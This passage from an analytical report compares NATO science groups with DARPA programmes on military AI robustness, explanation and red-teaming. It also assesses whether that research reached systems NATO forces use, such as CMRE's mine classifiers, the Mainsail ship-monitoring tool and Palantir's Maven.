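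SAIL-ON's researchers sorted surprises into eight types, and de Marchi and colleagues adopted this scheme in their survey of robustness for the STO group IST-169. Douglas Lange of the US Navy, a member of that group, then helped plan military experiments using the scheme. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023), which Lange co-wrote, applies the eight types to a simulated mission in which an AI-controlled jet must destroy an ammunition store guarded by two missile launchers.

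| Type of surprise | Example from chess | Example from the simulated mission |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns | A civilian town lies near the target |
| Agents | The opponent uses a new opening | The missiles have a longer range |
| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move | A launcher can move |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap places | A sensor stops sending data |
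| Interactions | Capturing a piece also costs you your own | A sensor sends false data |
| Rules or environment | All pieces advance every three turns | Everyone's weapons fire after a delay |
| Goals | A player must capture one piece of each type | The launchers' crews hunt the jet instead of guarding the store |
| Events | Captured pieces return later | An enemy fighter appears in mid-mission |

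The scheme gives testers a useful checklist. A team that has tested only new objects can see that seven other types of surprise remain to be tested. But the scheme can't produce surprises that nobody imagines, and Chadwick and colleagues acknowledge that some surprises fit more than one type.

NATO's 1999 air campaign against Serbia was part of their motive. Allied pilots met unexpectedly strong air defences and had to fly higher than planned, which made targets harder to find. The simulation included a similar change, an increase in the missiles' range, but the AI failed to detect it and kept sending aircraft to be shot down.

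A NATO group should fix a flaw in the proposed scoring before using it. A mission scores 1 if the jet destroys the target and survives, 0.5 if the agent aborts without losses, and 0 if it fails. An agent that aborts every mission without losses therefore averages 0.5 and beats one that succeeds 45% of the time and fails otherwise. Chadwick and colleagues also treat an abort or a win as a sign that the agent correctly detected the surprise, but SAIL-ON later found that an agent can do well without detecting anything.

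The paper describes plans and reports no results for SAIL-ON's agents on the mission. Holder and colleagues confirm that agents had to face a military task by the end of the programme, but they give no scores. These sources therefore show that NATO borrowed from DARPA, but not whether it benefited.

### SABER: attacking real vehicles

After GARD, DARPA still considered the security risks of AI on the battlefield "largely unknown", because researchers had tested attacks mainly in simulators or carefully controlled surroundings. DARPA wants its newer programme on attacks, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), to build a model "red team", a group that attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses.

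DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes more realistic targets than most published research uses. They are a self-driving ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. The red team has to consider several sensors at once, because a printed pattern that fools a colour camera may fail if the thermal camera still detects a warm engine. DARPA also plans to vary how much the red team knows about the system, which would show how much information an attack requires.

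The red team can combine physical tricks with ordinary hacking. Programme manager Nathaniel Bastian said researchers had not fully explored how an opponent might combine different weaknesses to cause real harm. An army would probably attack this way. For example, if it can jam a drone's radio so that the drone can't get help from an operator, it doesn't need to fool the drone's classifier perfectly.

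SABER is still young. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for the American electronics business of Britain's BAE Systems in February 2026. No test results appear to be public yet. A successful attack by a team with little inside knowledge would be much stronger evidence than any now available on radar, although neither vehicle in SABER's published description uses radar to recognise targets.

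### AI Quantified: guarantees for generative AI

DARPA (2024) announced AI Quantified (AIQ) to find mathematical guarantees for generative AI, including language models. Testers can measure how often a model fails on a sample of questions, but that rate is weak evidence of how the model will do on other kinds of questions. AIQ's researchers hope to predict performance beyond the sample by combining theory with measurement.

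For example, testers might find that a model makes an error in 1% of its summaries of ten-page intelligence reports. If mathematicians could prove that the error rate grows no faster than in proportion to the report's length, the rate for 50-page reports would be at most 5%, and nobody would have to test reports of that length. The guarantee would still depend on the original 1% being right and on a definition of error. The definition may be the harder part, since two officers can disagree about whether a summary left out something important.

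GrantExec's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* lists three levels of ambition: specific problems, classes of problems and "natural classes" of problems. Some teams develop the mathematics, and others check it on open-source models. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) announced the company's $3.7 million contract to lead the testing and build an evaluation toolkit, MAGNET. DARPA has apparently not published a guarantee for any model in military use. Even a good guarantee would need checking again whenever a force changed models, and American policy now favours switching to new models within weeks of their release.

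NATO's nearest equivalent is the task group meant to write a standard framework for assessing language models. Its aim is more modest, and it may well produce something usable sooner.

### Different questions, different means

The two approaches differ in more than size:

| | STO task groups | DARPA programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | What do allies already know, and what suits military needs? | Can a team build something that meets a new goal? |
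| Money | Countries pay for their own scientists' time | DARPA pays teams, often millions of dollars each |
| Experiments run | Mostly national tests that members contribute | User studies with 12,700 people in XAI; three large evaluations in SAIL-ON |
| Software released | Hardly any in public | Armory, ART, an XAI toolkit and SAIL-ON's test software |
| Users involved | Some groups consult them, but few measure their decisions | Many in XAI, mostly civilians; hardly any in SAIL-ON |

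CMRE is an exception to the left-hand column because it compared sonar classifiers in five unfamiliar areas and so measured how a real sensor responded to real changes. In that respect, its comparison was closer to military use than SAIL-ON's games.

### Does NATO only survey what others discover?

The IST-169 survey supports the criticism that NATO's research adds little to DARPA's. It took its sets of inputs, measures and types of surprise from other people's work, and it appears to have misread one of the measures. An ally could have avoided the mistake by reading the original papers. Allies also do not necessarily need NATO as an intermediary, because DARPA let foreign organisations apply to SAIL-ON, subject to security and export rules, and the Australian National University led one of the teams.

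NATO's defenders can reply that surveying research is useful. Most allies have nothing like DARPA, and a defence ministry with a few AI specialists can't follow thousands of papers a year. That ministry may benefit more from a group that agrees on terms, pools data and sends experts home better informed than from another algorithm.

The evidence for this reply is weakest on shared terms, since the STO has no approved vocabulary for AI. It is a little stronger on shared data, thanks to projects such as SET-288, but most of the sharing stops when the project ends. The argument about experts is the most plausible and the hardest to test. Lange's work shows how one person can carry an idea between DARPA and NATO, but nobody seems to have counted how often this happens or studied whether it changes what a country buys.

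DARPA trains experts too. Patrick Shafto led a university team in SAIL-ON and later managed AIQ. To contribute something distinct, NATO would have to train experts in countries that DARPA seldom funds and study questions that a single country has little reason to ask, such as how often two allies' classifiers make the same mistake.

### Have DARPA's answers lasted?

DARPA's larger experiments produced more answers, but few final ones. After years of work on defences in GARD, it started SABER to find out how serious the attacks are in the field. XAI and Assured Autonomy also left work for a successor. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* describes a new effort to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, so that people can verify and explain the result.

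Most teams in DARPA's XAI programme studied image classifiers and game-playing agents from before 2021, and their explanation methods may not work on a language model from 2026. The programme's findings about people should stay useful for longer, because analysts under time pressure read explanations much as they did five years ago. SAIL-ON's firewall doesn't depend on a particular kind of AI.

NATO could easily copy that firewall, because its members already keep most of their data from one another. For example, Norway could choose the surprises for a German classifier, such as snow, a new airfield or a truck with reflectors on its roof, without telling the German engineers what to expect. It could then run the test on its own computers with DARPA's free software and return only the scores.

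## Did the research reach systems that NATO forces use?

Some of it did. Staff at NATO's maritime headquarters use Mainsail, a machine-learning tool from CMRE, every day to watch for ships that might damage undersea cables. There is much less public evidence that the STO's research on trust reached such systems. The clearest evidence is a paper that contributed to NATO's AI strategy and a study of operators' trust in an AI tool during an exercise.

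### Five forms of transition

Defence officials call the move from research to use "transition". The table ranks several forms of transition by how close they come to a force's daily work.

| Grade | Form | Example | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A policy draws on the research | A strategy repeats a group's advice on explanations | Anyone who works differently as a result |
| 2 | A NATO standard includes it | Underwater robots share a message format | Countries that follow the standard |
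| 3 | Forces use the software in an exercise | A robot runs a mine classifier for two weeks | A user after the scientists go home |
| 4 | A purchase requirement includes it | A navy demands a set detection rate in unfamiliar seas | A product that meets the requirement |
| 5 | A system in service uses it | Watch officers rely on the tool every day | Evidence that it works well |

A high grade doesn't mean that the research was good or important. A bad classifier can stay in service for years, and a standard that 20 navies follow may save more lives than a tool used in one headquarters.

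Armed forces can also adopt software without considering the evidence about it. For example, a navy may install a research group's classifier but ignore the test that exposed its weaknesses.

### Why the path is long

NATO owns few weapons and sensors. Its members own nearly all the ships and aircraft and buy them under national rules, so a national buyer, and perhaps several, usually has to be convinced of an STO result's value before forces can use it.

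The task group disbands after its final report, so it can't make the case for using its results, and it has no budget for turning a prototype into a product. Countries that "elect to use their national resources" for the research, in the words of *Assessing Mission Impact of Cyberattacks* (2016), must decide again to spend them on developing the result.

Suppose a result depends on five people: one who reads the report, one who finds money for development, one who writes a requirement, one who picks the winning bid and one who persuades crews to use the product. If each succeeds 70% of the time, the result reaches the crews about 17% of the time. If one of the five always succeeded, this would rise only to 24%.

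Officials call the gap between research and purchase the "valley of death". SAS-140, an STO group on directed-energy weapons, proposed a scale of readiness levels to help new capabilities cross it. According to NATO STO, the gap comes earlier and is deeper for disruptive technologies. Machine learning has an extra difficulty, because a final report can contain the full design of an antenna but not the data a classifier needs. A navy with a different sonar would still have to collect and label its own images.

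### Standards mostly cover how machines communicate

The task group SET-269 studied the infrared signatures of ships, which are the heat patterns by which a camera or missile can find them. The work did not involve machine learning, but it shows how research can outlast the group that did it. The group's draft recommendation went to NATO's standards office, which still exists after the group has disbanded.

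That puts SET-269 on the way to grade 2. NATO's directive on standards provides for agreements (STANAGs), which countries undertake to implement, and recommendations (STANRECs), which they may ignore. A draft recommendation is a modest result, though a buyer can copy it into a contract. The STO also ran SCI-SET-323, a study of the signature requirements ships need in operations, which its *Highlights 2022* lists among that year's projects.

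IST-174, a group on secure underwater communications, demonstrated its protocols in multinational exercises, and they are now part of NATO standardization agreements (STANAGs). CMRE's scientists also help to write STANAG 4817, a standard for controlling uncrewed craft from different countries. Another group, SCI-343, drafted a common language for assigning tasks to robots, such as identifying a suspected mine, and several countries' systems used it at the 2022 exercises off Portugal.

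All of this is useful, but it concerns how machines communicate, not whether a classifier's answer is right. Communication is easier to standardise because a message either has the agreed format or doesn't. A robustness standard would first need a metric, and the IST-169 survey ended with the question of which metric fits which model. The STO has no agreed test of explanations to include in a standard.

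Some country may nonetheless have put a measure from these groups into a contract. An outsider would have trouble finding out, since the technical parts of a military tender often go only to the bidders. In its highlights for 2024, NATO STO reports that international acquisition programmes adopted the results of MSG-195, a group on cloud-based simulation. That adoption would be grade 4. STO reports no similar success for a study of robustness, explanation or radar recognition, but this is weak evidence because the highlights cover only a few dozen of more than 400 activities.

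### Mine-hunting software has reached exercises

CMRE's mine classifiers receive grade 3 because they ran aboard the robot MUSCLE during the 2022 exercises. The newer detector was too demanding for MUSCLE's computer. Pailhas and colleagues developed it with the French defence procurement agency and France's mine countermeasures programme, but they do not report that France adopted it.

Three years later, CMRE was still collecting sonar images to improve automatic recognition. In its account of the mine-warfare programme in 2025, CMRE describes trials and demonstrations but names no navy that uses the classifiers.

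Navies have meanwhile bought mine-hunting technology from companies. Thales has delivered the parts of a mine-hunting package to the French and British navies, which are using them in qualification processes, according to Naval News' *Thales’ Expeditionary PathMaster Concept Integrates Existing Tools*. Thales used data from the two navies to develop the package further. SeeByte's company page *ATR System* lists six navies that the company has supplied with software for recognising mine-like objects, including the American, British, Dutch and Belgian navies. Poland's armed forces also bought a SeeByte package with automatic target recognition, according to Marine Technology News' *Seetrack Military Mcm Evaluator Software News*.

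SeeByte trains its algorithms on data from its customers, so it can keep receiving images of the seabeds where they will use its software. CMRE has to organise sea trials to get such images.

CMRE does have commercial ties, though. Its predecessor itself bought SeeByte's detection and classification software, according to Shephard (2011). MUSCLE is a General Dynamics vehicle with a Thales sonar, according to Marine Technology News (2019). These companies may have learned from CMRE, but their sales to it don't show that they adopted its algorithms.

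A navy could try CMRE's classifiers without replacing its existing software, because SeeByte lets customers add algorithms from other suppliers. It would first have to check that the classifiers work on its sonar images, because SeeByte's software analyses ordinary side-scan sonar, while CMRE trained the classifiers on sharper images from synthetic aperture sonar.

### Mainsail has users who help to pay for it

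Mainsail is the best example of transition, at grade 5. It alerts operators to ships that behave oddly near undersea cables and pipelines, such as by leaving their expected course. *New NATO AI tool can flag vessels behaving suspiciously* (Min, 2025) reports that it uses satellite images, sonar and underwater sensors. Staff at NATO's centre for the security of undersea infrastructure use it daily, according to CMRE's *Critical Undersea Infrastructure and Support to Operations*. The grade carries a reservation because CMRE still calls Mainsail an "operational prototype" and spent part of 2025 preparing it for production.

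Mainsail got further than the mine classifiers because its second funder, Allied Maritime Command, has staff who use the software. NATO Allied Command Transformation funds both, but it has no minehunters to equip. It brought Mainsail's users together with CMRE's developers, and CMRE then made changes that the users asked for, such as adding data sources and handling urgent alerts better.

Mainsail was also easier to deliver, because software for one headquarters doesn't have to fit many countries' ships and sonars. Two cases are too few to tell which advantage mattered more.

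CMRE's account doesn't give Mainsail's error rates, which could determine whether the system is useful or a nuisance. If it monitored 2,000 ships a day and wrongly flagged 1% of them, operators would get about 600 false alerts a month.

One of the improvements should help with this by letting operators play back a ship's track and see what the ship did before the alert. CMRE doesn't present the feature as explainable AI, but it gives operators evidence they can check themselves. Users requested it, and CMRE doesn't credit it to any STO study of explanations.

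CMRE also wrote software for a towed sonar that the Italian company Leonardo developed for the Italian Navy's Thaon di Revel-class frigates. The software predicts how well the sonar will work, to help crews decide how to use it. Fincantieri WASS, another Italian company, funded improvements in 2025. CMRE doesn't describe the software as machine learning, but the example is still useful because the software was part of a sonar project for a particular navy, so nobody had to find a buyer afterwards.

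### ANTICIPE and Maven

The task group IST-192 built ANTICIPE, a tool that automatically extracts and processes critical information for commanders. It reached grade 3 when the group tried it in an exercise based on Article 5, NATO's mutual defence clause. NATO STO describes it as the first AI decision aid to reach that grade. The researchers also studied the operators' trust, workload and situational awareness, and no other STO work on trust came as close to a working headquarters. The summary gives no measurements, and the group's technical report was not yet available.

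Soon afterwards, NATO bought a much larger system for similar work, the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir. Its communications agency completed the purchase in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. Maven combines information from many sources and uses machine learning and language models to support planning and targeting. NATO said the purchase took only six months from setting out the requirement.

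No task group could have formed, done a study and reported in six months, so only research that already existed could have shaped the purchase. This included ANTICIPE, whose experiments dealt with questions that any buyer of Maven should ask. Neither NATO's announcement of the purchase nor the STO's summary of ANTICIPE connects the two.

The announcement gave no error rates and described no test of whether officers could spot a wrong recommendation. NATO may have run such tests and kept the results secret. It could also draw on the US military's years of experience with versions of Maven, but that would not fully replace tests at NATO, where officers from 32 countries work with different data, procedures and levels of English. Maven later received security accreditation, but this concerns the protection of information rather than the quality of the advice.

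Unlike most research results, the purchase also had a team to bring the product into use. NITECH, a magazine about NATO technology, published an article by Colonel Arnel David on "delivering machine speed capability" with Task Force Maven. ANTICIPE would have needed a similar team to get from one exercise into daily use.

### Task Force X

STO work reached Task Force X, NATO's effort to use uncrewed vessels and other drones at sea. Allied Command Transformation launched the task force in early 2025 to strengthen maritime security, according to GovConExec's *NATO Looks to Beef Up Maritime Security Task Force*.

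That year CMRE tested its control and communications software at CWIX, an annual NATO exercise that checks whether different systems can work together. The software received live data from several dozen craft in the Baltic, including those of Task Force X. In September it connected more than 200 platforms and sensors off Portugal and handled several thousand messages a minute. CMRE reports both tests. The software earns grade 3 because it was connected to real vessels.

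These figures show that the network could carry the traffic, but they don't measure how often a vessel's software mistakes a fishing boat for a spy ship, which a commander would need to know before relying on its reports. CMRE is well placed to measure this because it is technical lead for the task force's Arctic trials and could compare the vessels' reports with what its own research ship observes. The results would be timely because NATO's assistant secretary general for innovation, Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, wants to expand the task force and run more AI pilot projects.

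### Adopt, buy, and only then create

In January 2026, NATO's new Alliance Digital Strategy turned the preference for existing products into a rule. NATO wants to obtain digital capabilities as services where it can. Otherwise it will adopt what it or a member country already owns or, failing that, buy off the shelf, and it will create something new only "as a last resort". The strategy guides NATO's own bodies and is advice for member countries, but is mandatory for those that join the networks of NATO-led operations.

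The rule still leaves room for research. Mainsail came from NATO's own laboratory and its staff already use it, so it should count as something to adopt. A task group with only an idea would have a harder case, because it would have to show that no ally or company already has a solution.

The strategy calls for faster and wider use of AI "with consideration for" the principles of responsible use. A supplier could satisfy that wording without passing any particular test. One of the strategy's measures of progress is how much AI and automated decision support improve operational effectiveness. None of the measures it names covers wrong outputs, although NATO plans to define more measures.

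A headquarters could look successful on such a measure while its work got worse. For example, its analysts might assess 200 reports a day and get 5% wrong without AI, but assess 300 and get 10% wrong with it. Output would rise by half, but wrong assessments would triple, from 10 to 30 a day.

The allies' 24-month limit for adopting new products also makes it harder for new research to influence purchases. If a task group and a product purchase both started in January 2026, the product should be in service by January 2028, but the group would probably not report until the end of 2028. Large purchases will follow the faster timetable. At the Ankara summit in 2026, allies announced over $40 billion for counter-drone systems over five years, with a marketplace of "NATO-tested" products (NATO). Researchers who want to influence those purchases need to have their test methods ready beforehand.

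### How much does silence prove?

For most of these studies, there is no public evidence that NATO forces adopted the research beyond an exercise. They may still have done so, and the lack of evidence is a strong sign that they didn't only if a success would probably have been announced.

Let *t* be the chance that a result reached a force, judged before looking for evidence, and *v* the chance that a success would be visible to the public. After a careful search that finds nothing, the chance of a hidden success is

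*t*(1 − *v*)/(1 − *tv*).

Suppose the chance that a project's research reached a system in use (*t*) is 30%. CMRE depends on paying customers and would want to advertise a navy's use of its mine classifiers, so the chance that such use would become public (*v*) might be 80%. If no use has been reported, the chance that it happened falls to about 8%. A country that used an STO study to specify a secret radar classifier would have good reason not to disclose it. If *v* is only 10% in that case, the lack of a public report lowers the chance from 30% to 28%.

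The percentages are guesses, and CMRE's public silence may be weaker evidence than they imply, because the centre also reports to the STO's board at a higher classification. Even so, it is reasonable to conclude from the public record that no navy had openly adopted CMRE's mine classifiers by the end of 2025. The same record supports hardly any conclusion about radar recognition.

### Bypassed by purchases, or carried home by experts?

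Critics can argue that fast commercial purchases bypass the research. The purchase of Maven supports this argument, as do navies' purchases of mine-hunting software from Thales and SeeByte. On this view, the STO's reports arrive too late, and a company with a finished product and a support team will win the contract even if nobody has measured how well people use the product.

One argument is that research reaches forces through the people who do it. SET-322, a task group that developed ways to evaluate software for tracking targets and combining sensor data, held its last meeting in March 2026. Its members came from laboratories, universities and companies in 12 NATO countries, according to CS Sopra Steria's *NATO SET 322 RTG concludes three years of collaborative research*, and a scientist from Dstl, the British defence laboratory, led it. Members can apply the group's methods without citing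 NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO). Those who return to government laboratories can use the methods in the next purchase, and those who return to companies can use them to improve a product before a customer tests it.

The research probably does influence purchases without leaving a trace, and the French agency's work with CMRE shows how closely researchers and buyers can cooperate. But a purchase alone is not evidence of such influence, because buyers who had never heard of the research could have made the same one.

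Both sides can be partly right, because experts can influence a commercial purchase by deciding how to test the product. A company's classifier needs testing in unfamiliar seas as much as one from CMRE. An evaluation method is also easier to adopt than a prototype, since it needs no production line or crew training. The critics have a stronger case about prototypes, because companies have money and staff that a task group lacks.

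Two years after each research group ends, the STO could ask the group's members to name one requirement, test or contract that changed because of the work, and publish only the totals. If 10 of 15 members could name one, that would be good evidence that experts put the research to use in their own countries. If only one could, the STO would have a good reason to find a user for each project before it starts, as it did with Mainsail.
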